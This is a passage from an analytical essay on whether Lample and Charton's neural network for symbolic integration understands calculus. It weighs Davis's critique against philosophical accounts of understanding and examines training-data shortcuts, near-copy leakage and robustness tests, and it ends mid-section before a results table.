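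x²·(tan²(x) + 1) + 2x·tan(x) + 1

The integral is x²·tan(x) + x, which the product rule confirms, since the derivative of tan(x) is tan²(x) + 1. This is another sum that can't be integrated term by term, because neither x²·(tan²(x) + 1) nor 2x·tan(x) has an elementary antiderivative by itself. So the network was not simply reproducing its teacher, SymPy, although it solved fewer backward problems overall. Someone in Pasechnik's thread tried integrals from the same list on FriCAS, which implements more of the Risch algorithm, and reported no bad surprises. A better symbolic program could therefore solve at least some of the integrals that SymPy could not.

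Checking an answer also takes more symbolic work than differentiating it. Daly generated random formulas for Axiom and compared the integrals it found with the formulas he expected. Some matched, others differed by a constant, and others needed heavy simplification before he could show that they agreed. Some comparisons failed altogether, partly because computer algebra systems define some trigonometric functions differently. A correct answer from the network can fail the check for the same reasons, which makes the network's score too low.

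### Whether the argument reaches understanding

Davis compares the network to the worst possible student in a calculus class. This student understands none of the concepts and has not learned the rules, but has looked at 80 million examples and has a feeling for what functions and their integrals look like. The comparison has to be about how the student gets the answers, because a mark of 98 percent would put the student among the best in the class.

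Fateman proposed a harsher comparison in Pasechnik's thread. He imagined multiplying 10,000 large primes together in pairs and storing the 100 million products with their factors. A program could factor these products much faster than Mathematica by looking them up, but it could not factor anything else. Fateman asked whether this was a fair comparison to the integration program. It is not, because Lample and Charton tested their network on new problems, and a lookup table would have failed almost all of them. Barket and colleagues do warn that the generators can produce problems that differ only in their coefficients, so some of the "new" problems may have been near copies. Davis's student, who has a feeling for what answers look like, fits the test results better than Fateman's table does.

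Davis's evidence that the network lacks understanding is that its output is occasionally not a well-formed expression. An example in prefix notation would be `+ 2 * 3`, where the multiplication sign has only one number to work on. Someone who knew what multiplication was would presumably write this only by a slip. Lample and Charton report that such errors were rare, however, so the network had learned the grammar of formulas from examples almost without exception. A filter that allowed only well-formed sequences would also have removed these errors without changing the network's weights. The filter would therefore eliminate Davis's evidence without giving the network any understanding it had lacked.

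His other claims are better supported, but they would not establish this one. A narrow test limits what a high score can prove, but it gives no reason to think that the network would do badly elsewhere, let alone that it understands nothing. If the network missed the identity sin²(u) + cos²(u) = 1, that would show only that it lacks one fact about trigonometry or cannot use it in that setting. People who understand integration overlook identities too.

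The model's reliance on SymPy also does not settle whether it understands the mathematics. Students learn from worked examples that other people prepared and look up answers at the back of the book, and where the examples came from is a separate question from what the students learned.

The fact that the network always answers comes closest to supporting Davis's argument. Anyone who knows that an antiderivative of f is a function whose derivative is f can test a proposed answer by differentiating it, and would withhold one that failed. The network gives wrong formulas the same way it gives right ones. But it could not withhold an answer, and its training never rewarded it for doing so. A person required to write a formula for every question would also write one for exp(x²).

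Together, these claims show that beating Mathematica does not imply understanding calculus, but they do not show that the network understands nothing. Part of the student comparison can be tested, since researchers can check whether the network has learned the rules by giving it problems that the rules cover, as Welleck and colleagues later did with the released model. Whether it understands the concepts depends on what understanding means, which Davis does not define.

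Facebook AI's claim that the network uses "symbolic reasoning" has the same weakness. Facebook AI based it mainly on the test scores and on a comparison with people who are good at symbolic mathematics. It wrote that such people have a sense of what the solution should look like and "then do the necessary work to prove it". The network does only the first part, and SymPy does the proving. Davis and Facebook AI describe the network in nearly the same way, as having a sense of what the answer should look like, but they disagree about whether to call this symbolic reasoning.

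### What Charton has written since

Charton has returned to the question several times, though he doesn't name Davis in the two accounts that bear on it most directly. In his slides for *Problem solving as a translation task*, a talk given in 2023 or later, he describes the integration network's training as "a pure language task" and adds that "the model has no understanding of maths". This looks like agreement with Davis, but he may only be describing the starting point, because he also writes that a network about to learn greatest common divisors "knows no maths" and goes on to ask what such networks learn. Charton had also become more cautious about comparing the integration network with computer algebra systems. He still writes on one slide that it outperforms the best of them, but in his summary he calls its performance "comparable" to Mathematica's on problems like those it trained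 on, and adds that generalizing beyond them is hard.

Charton's fullest answer to critics of this kind is *What is my math transformer doing?* (2022), which disputes the idea that transformers only interpolate between memorized examples and produce absurd answers when they fail. He trained a transformer to diagonalize symmetric 5×5 matrices, which are square tables of numbers that stay the same when flipped across the diagonal. Diagonalizing such a matrix means finding its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain vectors, and a second matrix built from those vectors. In a correct solution, the rows of this second matrix all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and so are its columns.

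The network was right on 92.0 percent of 50,000 new matrices. Its eigenvalues were within 1 percent of the correct values in 99.9 percent of cases, so nearly all of its about 4,000 wrong answers contained correct eigenvalues. The rows and columns had the right length in 98.9 percent of cases. Almost all the failures came from rows or columns that were not quite perpendicular. A network that solved only 43 percent of larger, 6×6 problems still found the eigenvalues 99.6 percent of the time. Charton concludes that the networks had learned real mathematical properties of the solution and stayed "roughly right" when they failed.

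He also found that a network could handle matrices unlike most of those it had trained on. One network trained on 8×8 matrices with a wide spread of positive and negative eigenvalues. Only about 0.4 percent of these matrices had all positive eigenvalues, but the network scored between 97 and 100 percent on three collections made up entirely of such matrices. The choice of training data mattered a great deal, since a network trained on the usual sort of random 5×5 matrix scored 5 percent or less on the same three kinds of collection.

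These results count against a general claim that transformers can only memorize and interpolate. They are weaker evidence about integrals, for which Charton reports no similar analysis of wrong answers. He counted a diagonalization as correct if it was within 5 percent of the target, and an eigenvalue that is off by half a percent is still useful. But an antiderivative with a slightly wrong coefficient has the wrong derivative, so it fails the SymPy check.

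## What understanding an integral could mean

Davis, Charton and the critics reported in Quanta Magazine all deny that the network understands mathematics, but none of them defines "understands". *A Neuro-Symbolic Method for Solving Differential and Functional Equations* (2020), a paper on a rival technique, repeats Davis's comparison with the worst possible student and attributes the likeness to a lack of "inherent understanding or appreciation for any of the concepts". Davis's student hasn't learned the rules either, which is a separate failing. People often know the rules without the concepts, or the concepts without the rules, and many students can integrate a polynomial without being able to say what an integral is.

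The same vagueness affects the wider argument about AI. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey that asked 480 language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Fifty-one percent agreed that it could, and 49 percent disagreed. Two respondents could have agreed on how such models work and still given opposite answers.

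In the dispute over integrals, "understanding" could mean any of four things:

- having a rule, which means applying it correctly wherever it holds;
- knowing the reasons, which means knowing why the rule works and what an integral is for;
- using the right kind of process to reach the answers;
- grasping meaning, so that the symbols stand for something to whoever or whatever manipulates them.

### Having a rule

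In *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, Richard Skemp (1976) noted that mathematics teachers were using "understanding" in two ways. He describes a pupil who missed the lesson on the area of a rectangle. The teacher tells him to multiply the length by the breadth, and the pupil replies "Oh, I see" and gets the exercises right. Skemp calls this instrumental understanding, or "rules without reasons". Relational understanding is knowing both what to do and why.

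Instrumental understanding is still an achievement, because the pupil must apply a rule wherever it holds and nowhere else. Skemp describes a boy who had learned to multiply decimals by ignoring the decimal points and putting them back at the end. He used the same method for division and found that 4.8 ÷ 0.6 was 0.08, when the answer is 8. In calculus, a student might apply the sum rule to a product and integrate x·x as (x²/2)·(x²/2), or x⁴/4, whose derivative is x³, not x².

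To find out whether a solver has a rule, we need to test it on problems from across the rule's range and some from just outside it. The pattern of errors matters as much as their number. Someone who has the sum rule may still drop a sign in a polynomial with twelve terms, and we would expect such slips to become more common as the problems get longer. But a solver that could integrate the constants 7 and 9 but not 8 wouldn't have the constant rule, however high its average score.

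Davis's student lacks even Skemp's instrumental understanding. If the network turned out to have the rules, the comparison would be wrong, but Davis could still be right that the network has no idea what an integral is. Mathematica already applies thousands of rules more reliably than any student, and hardly anyone would say that it understands calculus. So most people who ask whether the network understands integrals want to know more than whether it has the rules.

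### Knowing the reasons

We can explain the rules of integration in terms of area. Let A(x) be the area under the curve f between a fixed starting point and x. Moving x to the right by a small distance h adds a thin strip about f(x) high and h wide, so the area grows by roughly f(x)·h. Its rate of growth is therefore f(x), which makes A an antiderivative of f. To find the area between two points a and b, we take any antiderivative F and compute F(b) − F(a). For f(x) = x², one antiderivative is F(x) = x³/3, so the area between 0 and 3 is 9.

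Anyone who knows this can see why the simpler rules hold. The region under a horizontal line of height k from 0 to x is a rectangle, so its area is kx. Adding two functions adds their heights at every point, so it adds their areas. The constant C never affects an area, because it cancels in the subtraction. The same person can also see that the area under exp(x²) between 0 and 1 is a definite number, about 1.46, even though the function has no elementary antiderivative.

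Skemp held that new tasks reveal relational understanding. He imagined two groups of children learning music on paper, with only one group learning which sounds the marks represent. Both could learn to transpose a melody from C major to A major, but only the group that knew the sounds could be expected to write an accompaniment. In a real example, Peter Burney, a student teacher who suspected that his class did not understand area, asked for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards. The class answered "300 square centimetres". When he asked why it wasn't square yards, they said that area is always in square centimetres.

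Nobody can ask the Lample–Charton model questions like Burney's, because its vocabulary has no symbols for the ends of an interval and no words for an explanation. Nothing in its training connected a formula with a graph, an area or even the formula's value at a point. In this sense Davis is almost certainly right that the network doesn't know what an integral is. But that follows from the choice of training data, and it would still be true if the network had solved every test problem.

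General language models can answer questions about area in words. *Understanding Understanding*, a 2024 framework paper, proposes judging machines by questions, answers and explanations together, and lets the evaluator vary all three. But calculus textbooks often explain the area argument, so a model could repeat the explanation without understanding it. A better test would be whether the model can apply the explanation to a case the textbooks don't cover.

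### Using the right kind of process

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues that how a system reaches its answers matters as well as the answers. He imagines programmers who list every typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which at least one party's remarks make sense. The list would be enormous but finite. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply.

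For integrals, Block's kind of table would list every function up to a certain length with its antiderivative. Fateman's table of factored products would fail on anything new, but Block's would have no gaps within its range, so neither held-out problems nor a thorough test of the rules within that range would show that it was a table.

Nobody could build such a table. Writing down the 10³⁴ or so formulas that Lample and Charton's generators start from would take about 300 trillion years at a trillion a second, so the network must use a more efficient method. But Block's argument doesn't depend on whether anyone could build the machine. He argues that correct answers, however many, do not logically guarantee the right kind of process.

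One published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. For integrals, behaviour would eventually distinguish the table from the constant rule, because the table stops at its longest entry and the rule works for numbers of any length.

Block thought it would be chauvinist to deny intelligence to Martians because their minds processed information differently from ours, so his argument does not require a network to integrate the way a student does on paper. He also accepted that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it. He thought his table lacked a certain "richness" of processing, but admitted that he could not say exactly what this consists of. Many kinds of processing could fall between the table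 and a general method, including that of Davis's student, who has a feeling for what answers look like.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, try to describe that middle ground. They treat understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels of it inside a network. At the conceptual level, one internal representation covers many appearances of the same thing. For integrals, it might cover both 1/√log(x) and √(1/log(x)). State-of-the-world understanding links concepts into facts that could have been otherwise, such as who was a physicist, and has little to do with calculus. At the level of principles, the network uses a compact mechanism instead of many memorized cases. For example, one mechanism might handle every constant, without separate associations for 7, 8 and 9.

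Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is a small network that learned a general method for addition with remainders. They argue that the network meets the usual philosophical conditions for explanatory understanding, because its method relies on true facts of geometry and unifies many separate answers. Skemp would probably have called this understanding instrumental. The method works for every case, but Beckmann and Queloz offer no evidence that the network represents why it works. Relying on true facts doesn't show this, since a pocket calculator's method relies on them too.

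Their account of how such mechanisms coexist is more useful for the dispute over integrals. They describe language models as a "motley mix" of memorized text, shallow shortcuts and general methods that operate at the same time. A poor method can override a sound one. For example, some models contain a mechanism that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, yet they are less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are implausible. If the Lample–Charton model is a mixture of this kind, it could integrate one function by a general method and the next by its resemblance to training examples, and there would be no single answer to whether it uses the right process.

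### Grasping meaning

John Searle (1980) makes a broader argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others, which he identifies only by their shapes. The people outside regard one batch as a story, another as questions about it and his responses as answers, but he doesn't know this. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he has everything that a computer running the same program would have, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

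The most common objection Searle reports is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands English fully, French less well and German less well still. But he puts the computer in the same class as his car and adding machine, and writes that its understanding "is zero".

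In a calculus version of Searle's room, someone who has never heard of calculus receives a row of shapes, looks up instructions and hands back the shapes for x + sin(x) + tan(x). She would not understand integration. Her instructions could be the Risch algorithm, so the argument applies to Mathematica and SymPy as much as to a neural network. If Davis meant that the network lacks understanding in Searle's sense, his examples would be irrelevant, because a network that simplified every expression and recognized every impossible integral would lack it too. He presumably meant a kind of understanding that a better system could have.

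Mathematics is a less obvious case for Searle than stories about restaurants. The man in his Chinese room cannot connect the Chinese word for a hamburger with hamburgers. Mitchell and Krakauer report a similar argument about the word "tickle", which people understand through a sensation rather than through other words. There is no sensation of an antiderivative, which is defined by a relation between functions. Most of what a mathematician knows about it is how it relates to areas, rates of change and other functions, and instructions could include many of these relations. Searle would answer that no number of instructions for handling symbols adds up to meaning. A test will not change the mind of anyone who accepts this, since the man in the room gives the same answers as someone who understands.

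### Finitely many examples fit many rules

Saul Kripke showed in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that even the claim that someone has a rule is hard to establish. Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her earlier sums fit quus, and by that rule she should have answered 5. She might reply that she learned to add by counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. Pointing to how she is inclined to answer doesn't help either, because people are also inclined to make mistakes.

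The puzzle carries over to integrals. Suppose a rule gives the integral of a constant k as kx up to k = 1,000 and as (k + 1)x beyond that. Any worked examples with constants up to 1,000, a student's or a network's, fit this rule as well as the real one. If nothing about the student settles which rule she follows, it is unfair to demand that something about the network should. Kripke's solution was that we credit someone with the concept of addition when her answers agree with the answers the rest of us are inclined to give. A network could meet or fail that standard on the same evidence as a student.

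In practice, nobody seriously suspects a student of using "quus", but a network can learn a rule that only partly matches the intended one, as Charton's network for greatest common divisors did. An examiner who happened to choose only pairs whose greatest common divisor was 1, 2 or 5 could have concluded that this network had learned the intended rule. To test a network, we therefore have to guess which other rules fit its training examples and choose problems on which those rules and the intended one give different answers.

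The problem remains when researchers look inside the network. They often search for an internal representation of a feature by showing the network examples with and without that feature. Beckmann and Queloz note that texts about politicians also contain the features "political" and "person". Unless the contrasting examples rule these out, researchers may mistake one of them for "politician".

### The connectionist reply

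Connectionists, who use neural networks to model human thought, question whether people have rules in the strict sense. Jay McClelland, a psychologist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that in a network "there's no separation between the rules and the exceptions". A textbook gives the power rule and lists 1/x as an exception, but a network has no separate place for the exception because training adjusts the same weights to fit both cases.

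*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a 2026 essay apparently by Andrew Lampinen, develops this view. Lampinen's similar argument about the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad appears in The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols*. The essay's central claim is that people are poor at logic and good at patterns. They write symbols on paper to break a hard inference into steps that are each easy to see. With practice they learn to do some of the steps in their heads, though never perfectly, and much of a mathematician's expertise is seeing which step to try. On this view, a feeling for what an answer should look like is also a large part of the best student's understanding.

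The essay supports this with evidence that people follow rules unreliably. Adults taught something new in an experiment may apply it systematically only 70 to 90 percent of the time. In one of the author's studies, people worked through examples of cyclic groups, number systems that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and then scored close to chance on formal questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians publish proofs with errors. If having a rule meant never departing from it, few people would have any, so it makes more sense to treat having one as a matter of degree.

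Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that the abilities of neural networks weaken the case for regarding human thought as symbolic. That case rested partly on how people combine ideas and how quickly they learn. But speed of learning still sets people apart from the Lample–Charton model. Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as needing little data and favouring simple models, while that model was trained on 80 million worked examples, far more than any student needs to learn integration.

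Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wrote the book *Rebooting AI* with Davis, has long defended the opposite view. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022), he wrote that neural networks rely on "statistical correlations, rather than an algebra of abstraction". He noted that Minerva, then a leading AI system for mathematics, still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. He thought a network might learn to manipulate symbols, but that the networks of the time could not do so reliably. The evidence has changed since then. A language model's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for almost 90 years, prompted the 2026 essay. But Marcus and the connectionists disagree less than their language suggests about how to test whether a system has learned a rule. Both would look at how well it handles cases unlike those it learned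 from.

The connectionist reply weakens any argument that infers a complete lack of understanding directly from a network's mistakes. Human and network mistakes still differ, because people can distrust a hunch and check it, which Beckmann and Queloz regard as a distinctive human ability. A student who suspects that x⁴/4 is wrong can differentiate it, but the Lample–Charton model had no way to do that before answering. The reply also doesn't affect Searle's argument, since he had already accepted that understanding comes in degrees and still held that the computer has none.

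### What experiments can reach

Experiments on a network's answers cannot settle whether its symbols mean anything to it in Searle's sense. Researchers can't test whether the Lample–Charton model knows the reasons for its answers, because they can't ask it about them, but they can test this in models that answer in words. Claims about how a network reaches its answers need evidence from inside the network. Researchers can record and alter a network's internal workings in far more detail than those of a student's brain.

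Whether the network has the rules is the easiest of the four to test, but it calls for different tests from those we give students. When a student passes a calculus exam, we assume she used the methods she was taught. Mitchell and Krakauer warn against assuming the same of a machine. They describe a language model, BERT, that came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then found that certain words in the answer choices, such as "not", helped predict the correct one. After they altered the test so that those words no longer helped, BERT did little better than random guessing. The equivalent for integrals is to identify regularities in the training problems, then set problems that can be solved by the same method but lack those regularities.

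## What the training data taught the model

The Lample–Charton model could have solved integrals without any calculus by storing its training problems with their answers and looking them up. Lample and Charton ruled out complete storage by counting the formulas that their generators can start from. If Eₙ is the number of formulas with n operators, then from n = 2 onwards

(n + 1)·Eₙ = (p₁ + 2Lp₂)(2n − 1)·Eₙ₋₁ − p₁²·(n − 2)·Eₙ₋₂

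Here p₁ = 15 is the number of functions such as sin and exp, p₂ = 4 is the number of arithmetic operations, and L = 11 is the number of symbols that can end a branch of the tree (x and ten integers). The starting values are E₀ = 11 and E₁ = 649. The published version of the rule has p₁ in the last term where the derivation requires p₁². This must be a misprint, because it gives 8,604,117.5 formulas with three operators, which is not a whole number.

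The corrected rule gives 66,847 formulas with two operators, about 8.6 million with three, 1.2 billion with four and 5.4 × 10³³ with 15. (The misprinted rule gives 5.8 × 10³³ with 15, so the error matters little.) The 80 million training examples could therefore include at most about one in 7 × 10²⁵ of the 15-operator formulas. Some formulas simplify to the same function, but that could not plausibly account for so large a gap.

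The count does not rule out two kinds of copying. The training set was large enough to include every formula with up to three operators, so the network may have memorized the answers to some very short problems. It could also have solved a long problem by adapting the answer it had learned for a similar one.

### Expecting answers of a certain length

A network can also pick up habits that work only on the problems its generator tends to produce. Lample and Charton looked for this by testing versions of the network on problems from generators they had not trained on. The table shows the percentage solved with greedy decoding and then with 50 candidates:

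| Trained on | Forward problems | Backward problems | By-parts problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 93.6 / 96.2 | 10.9 / 17.2 | 85.6 / 88.9 |
| Backward | 18.9 / 27.5 | 98.4 / 99.7 | 42.9 / 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 41.6 / 56.1 | 98.2 / 99.7 | 96.8 / 99.5 |
| All three | 89.1 / 94.3 | 98.1 / 99.7 | 97.2 / 99.7 |

The network trained on backward problems solved 27.5 percent of forward problems with 50 candidates, and the network trained on forward problems solved 17.2 percent of backward problems. Lample and Charton's explanation is that a network trained on backward problems learns that integration tends to shorten formulas, which isn't true of forward problems.

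An example from Davis shows where this regularity comes from. In prefix notation, sin(sin(sin(sin(x)))) takes five symbols. Its derivative is

cos(x) · cos(sin(x)) · cos(sin(sin(x))) · cos(sin(sin(sin(x))))

which takes 17. Backward generation makes the long formula the problem and the short one the answer. Integrals that go the other way are common in calculus courses, and the backward version failed on simple ones such as x⁵·sin(x). The answer to that problem has six terms:

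−x⁵·cos(x) + 5x⁴·sin(x) + 20x³·cos(x) − 60x²·sin(x) − 120x·cos(x) + 120·sin(x)

A simpler cause of some of the failures may be that the network was never trained on sequences of the required length. The longest answer in the backward data had 75 symbols, while the longest forward answer had 508. The longest forward problem had 69 symbols, while the average backward problem had 70.

The by-parts problems help separate the two explanations. Their answers average 26 symbols, well within the range of the backward version's training answers, but tend to be longer than the problems. The backward version solved 59.2 percent of them, while the forward version, which had trained on problems with long answers, solved 88.9 percent. This fits Lample and Charton's explanation, although the generators also differ in the kinds of functions they produce.

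Whichever explanation is right, the rules of integration hold for answers of any length, so the cross-generator scores are good evidence that a network trained on one generator had not learned those rules in general form. The network still solved nearly all new problems from its own generator, so the scores are not evidence that it copied answers.

Adding other kinds of training data removed most of the gap. Adding by-parts problems raised the backward version's score on forward problems from 27.5 to 56.1 percent, and adding forward problems raised it to 94.3 percent, with no loss on backward problems. Lample and Charton conclude that the apparent failure to generalize came from how they generated the data. They are right that the network could handle all three kinds of problem.

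Barket, England and Gerhard (2023), in *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, note that the mixture may have stopped the network from relying on such patterns, or may have taught it both sets of patterns. The 94.3 percent result does not distinguish between these possibilities, because the test problems again came from a generator used in training. A network that had learned both sets could recognize a short forward-style problem and expect a long answer, or recognize a long backward-style problem and expect a short one.

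Problems in neither style would be more informative. Davis suggested one kind, the sum of a typical forward problem and a typical backward problem. He argued that the generators would not produce such sums, so neither the training set nor the test set would contain them.

### The order of the factors

Davis also suspected that the network might use clues left behind by the program that differentiated the formulas. Take sin(exp(x²)). By the chain rule, its derivative is a product of three factors:

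2x · exp(x²) · cos(exp(x²))

The three factors of 2x · exp(x²) · cos(exp(x²)) could come in any of six orders without changing the function, but a program will probably always write them in the same one. If the factor from the outermost function always comes last, a network could find the cosine at the end of the problem, change it to a sine, copy its argument and produce sin(exp(x²)). It could do this without checking that the product of the other factors is the derivative of exp(x²), which is what makes the substitution valid.

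The generator simplified each derivative before storing it, so the order in the training data may come from the simplifier rather than the differentiator. The clue would remain either way, because the same simplifier prepared the training and test problems.

The suspicion is reasonable, but Davis wrote that it did not seem to have been tested, and no published test seems to have followed. Welleck and colleagues, who cite his criticisms as a motivation for their experiments, varied the coefficients, the number of terms and the size of the problems, but not the order of factors. The experiment would be easy to run on the released network. A researcher could take backward problems that the network solves, put the factors in the other five orders, and feed them in without simplifying them again. A large drop in accuracy would show that the network had relied on the order, and no drop would rule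 out this shortcut.

### Test problems that differ only in their constants

A held-out problem can be new and still be very close to one from training, which is a form of leakage. If the training set contains x·cos(2x) and the test set contains x·cos(5x), the network can reuse the form of the stored answer and only has to work out the new constants.

Barket and colleagues raise this objection in their 2023 paper, using figures from Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues (2019), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*. Piotrowski and colleagues had been training translation networks to rewrite formulas, and they added an analysis of Lample and Charton's data to an update of their paper. They replaced every constant in the problems with the same placeholder and counted how many test problems still had no match in the training set. Then they repeated the count ignoring plus and minus signs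 as well:

| Generator | Test problems | No match, ignoring constants | No match, ignoring constants and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 9,319 | 80% | 75% |
| Forward | 9,986 | 44% | 35% |
| By parts | 7,777 | 30% | 24% |

By the looser standard, about three quarters of the by-parts test problems and two thirds of the forward problems had a near copy in the training set. Backward problems, on which the network beat Mathematica, had the fewest near copies.

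The matches overstate the problem in one respect, since changing a constant can change the whole form of an answer. These three problems become identical when a placeholder replaces the constants:

- 1/(x² + 2x + 1) integrates to −1/(x + 1).
- 1/(x² + 2x + 2) integrates to arctan(x + 1).
- 1/(x² + 3x + 2) integrates to log((x + 1)/(x + 2)).

A network that solved one of these problems by copying the form of another's answer would be wrong. *Simplifying Polylogarithms with Machine Learning* (2022), which applies transformers to a family of special functions, makes the same point about its own data after the same check. In 2025, Barket and colleagues used placeholders to remove near copies from the data for their networks, which choose an integration method, but left the integers from −2 to 2 unmasked because these can affect how a function integrates. For example, x + 1 and (x + 1)⁻¹ have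 very different antiderivatives.

In another respect the check is too lenient, because it misses pairs of problems that differ only in the order of their terms, another kind of leakage that the polylogarithm paper warns about. Lample and Charton's simplifier would have removed some of these pairs by writing equal formulas the same way. But this also makes the order of terms more predictable, the kind of clue that worried Davis.

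We can estimate how much of the network's score the near copies could explain. Welleck and colleagues report that the released network, trained on all three kinds of problem, solved 95.6 percent of forward test problems, 99.5 percent of backward ones and 99.6 percent of by-parts ones with ten candidates. Suppose the network failed only on problems without a near copy. Those made up 35 percent of the forward problems, and the network failed 4.4 percent of all forward problems, so it would still have solved about 87 percent of those without a near copy. The same calculation gives about 99 percent for backward problems and 98 percent for by-parts problems. These figures are rough because the two teams may not have used exactly the same test problems.

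Copying the form of an answer and changing the constants cannot explain most of the network's success on new problems. The calculation does not cover other resemblances, such as two problems that differ only in that one has a sine where the other has a cosine.

A more direct test would be to remove the near copies and measure accuracy again. Piotrowski and colleagues did this for their own polynomial problems, where 5 to 15 percent of test problems differed from a training problem only in their variable names. Without those problems, accuracy fell by only one or two percent. They did not repeat the test on integrals, and they describe their analysis of the integration data as initial.

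### Building problems from the Risch algorithm

Barket and colleagues' 2023 paper offers a generator meant to avoid both the length patterns and the near copies. It uses conditions from the Risch algorithm to construct functions that must have an elementary antiderivative. A simplified version of one of their examples begins with a denominator, (log x + 1)(log x − 3), and gives each factor its own fraction with an unknown numerator:

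a(x)/(log x + 1) + b(x)/(log x − 3)

Most choices of a and b give a function without an elementary antiderivative. For instance, 1/(log x + 1) has none. The algorithm decides the matter by building a certain polynomial from the numerators and the denominator. An elementary antiderivative exists only if every root of that polynomial is a constant. In this example the roots are x·a(x) and x·b(x), so the numerators must be C₁/x and C₂/x for some constants C₁ and C₂. The program can then choose any constants, and the answer is

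C₁·log(log x + 1) + C₂·log(log x − 3)

A repeated factor in the denominator allows a greater variety of problems. With (log x + 1)(log x + x)², for example, one of the numerators can be any polynomial or quotient of polynomials. The generator needs neither a computer algebra system to solve a random integral, as forward generation does, nor a stock of known integrals, as by-parts generation does.

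Barket and colleagues compared 10,000 of their problem-answer pairs with samples of 10,000 from each of the 2019 generators. The problem and its answer differed in length by fewer than ten symbols in 86 percent of their pairs, compared with 65 percent of the by-parts pairs, 29 percent of the forward pairs and 9 percent of the backward pairs. After they replaced the constants with a placeholder, 97 percent of their problems were still unique.

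The length figure is a fair comparison, but the uniqueness figure is not. Barket and colleagues looked for duplicates within a set of 10,000 problems, whereas Piotrowski and colleagues compared test problems with training sets of tens of millions, where a near copy is much more likely. The 2023 generator also covers only functions built with logarithms and exponentials and leaves out roots. Barket and colleagues claim that the only patterns in their data are those an elementary antiderivative requires. This seems too strong, since the choice of denominators is also a pattern and leads to many answers made of logarithms.

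Barket and colleagues did not train a network to write antiderivatives from this data. Doing so would show whether more varied problems teach a network a more general method or only more patterns that work on particular kinds of problems.

### Integrals that SymPy could not solve

The best evidence against simple copying is that the forward version of the Lample–Charton model, which learned only from answers that SymPy had found, solved some integrals that SymPy could not. One of Lample and Charton's examples is

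1 + 2·cos(2x)/√(sin²(2x) + 1)

The answer is x + arcsinh(sin(2x)), where arcsinh is the inverse of the hyperbolic sine. The derivative of arcsinh(u) is u′/√(u² + 1), and here u = sin(2x). Another is

(x·tan(x) + log(x·cos(x)) − 1)/log²(x·cos(x))

which integrates to x/log(x·cos(x)), as the quotient rule confirms.

The network can't have copied these answers from its training data, because SymPy had never produced them. It must have used something it learned from problems that SymPy could solve. In the first case, this may have been the link between u′/√(u² + 1) and arcsinh(u), learned from simpler choices of u. That would be a usable piece of calculus, although it might work only for some choices of u.

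It is hard to say how far this ability went. Lample and Charton give examples of integrals that the network solved and SymPy did not, but they do not report how many there were. On backward problems overall, the network did worse than SymPy, whose solutions it had learned from. It solved 17.2 percent with 50 candidates, while SymPy solved 30 percent. An integral that SymPy cannot solve may also be close to the training data, because SymPy can fail when its search misses a step and may still solve a close variant.

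In *AlphaIntegrator*, Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev (2024) trained a small transformer on step-by-step solutions, most of them derived from SymPy's integrator. At each step, the network proposes a rule and the part of the formula to apply it to, and a symbolic program carries out the rule. On 10,000 held-out problems, this system solved 87.3 percent and SymPy's integrator solved 83.3 percent, although SymPy had 120 seconds per problem and the new system had ten. The new system also examined about half as many intermediate expressions per solved problem, 12.9 on average compared with 25.6. In one example, SymPy missed the substitution u = sin(2x).

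The comparison slightly favors the network, because Ünsal and colleagues enlarged the training data by using integration by parts to derive new solutions from known ones, and SymPy may not have been able to find some of these. Still, the result shows how a network can outdo the program that supplied its examples. SymPy's solutions contain the right steps, and a network that learns when each step tends to help can search better than SymPy's fixed routine. AlphaIntegrator never has to carry out the rules itself, though, whereas the Lample–Charton model has to get every sign and coefficient of the answer right.

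## Failures on altered, combined and larger problems

The Lample–Charton model has to write every coefficient of an answer itself, and it often gets them wrong on problems far simpler than those in its test sets. Welleck and colleagues showed this in 2021 with the released version, which was trained on all three kinds of integral. They gave it problems that follow the same integration rules as its training problems but have different numbers, more terms or more operators.

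For each problem they ran beam search with ten candidates, then used SymPy to differentiate each candidate and compare the result with the original function. Their strictest failure rate checks only the top-ranked candidate, which isn't always the greedy answer because a wider search can find a more probable one. A second rate counts a problem as failed only if all ten candidates are wrong, and a third allows 50 candidates. They counted an answer as correct when SymPy timed out, which can make the failure rates too low. SymPy also occasionally rejects a right answer, which can make them too high. They left out problems with hyperbolic functions, which SymPy simplifies poorly.

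### Changing the coefficients

The simplest test took seven one-term functions and varied only the coefficients k₁ and k₂, whole numbers from 1 to 100. These are the percentages of problems that the network failed:

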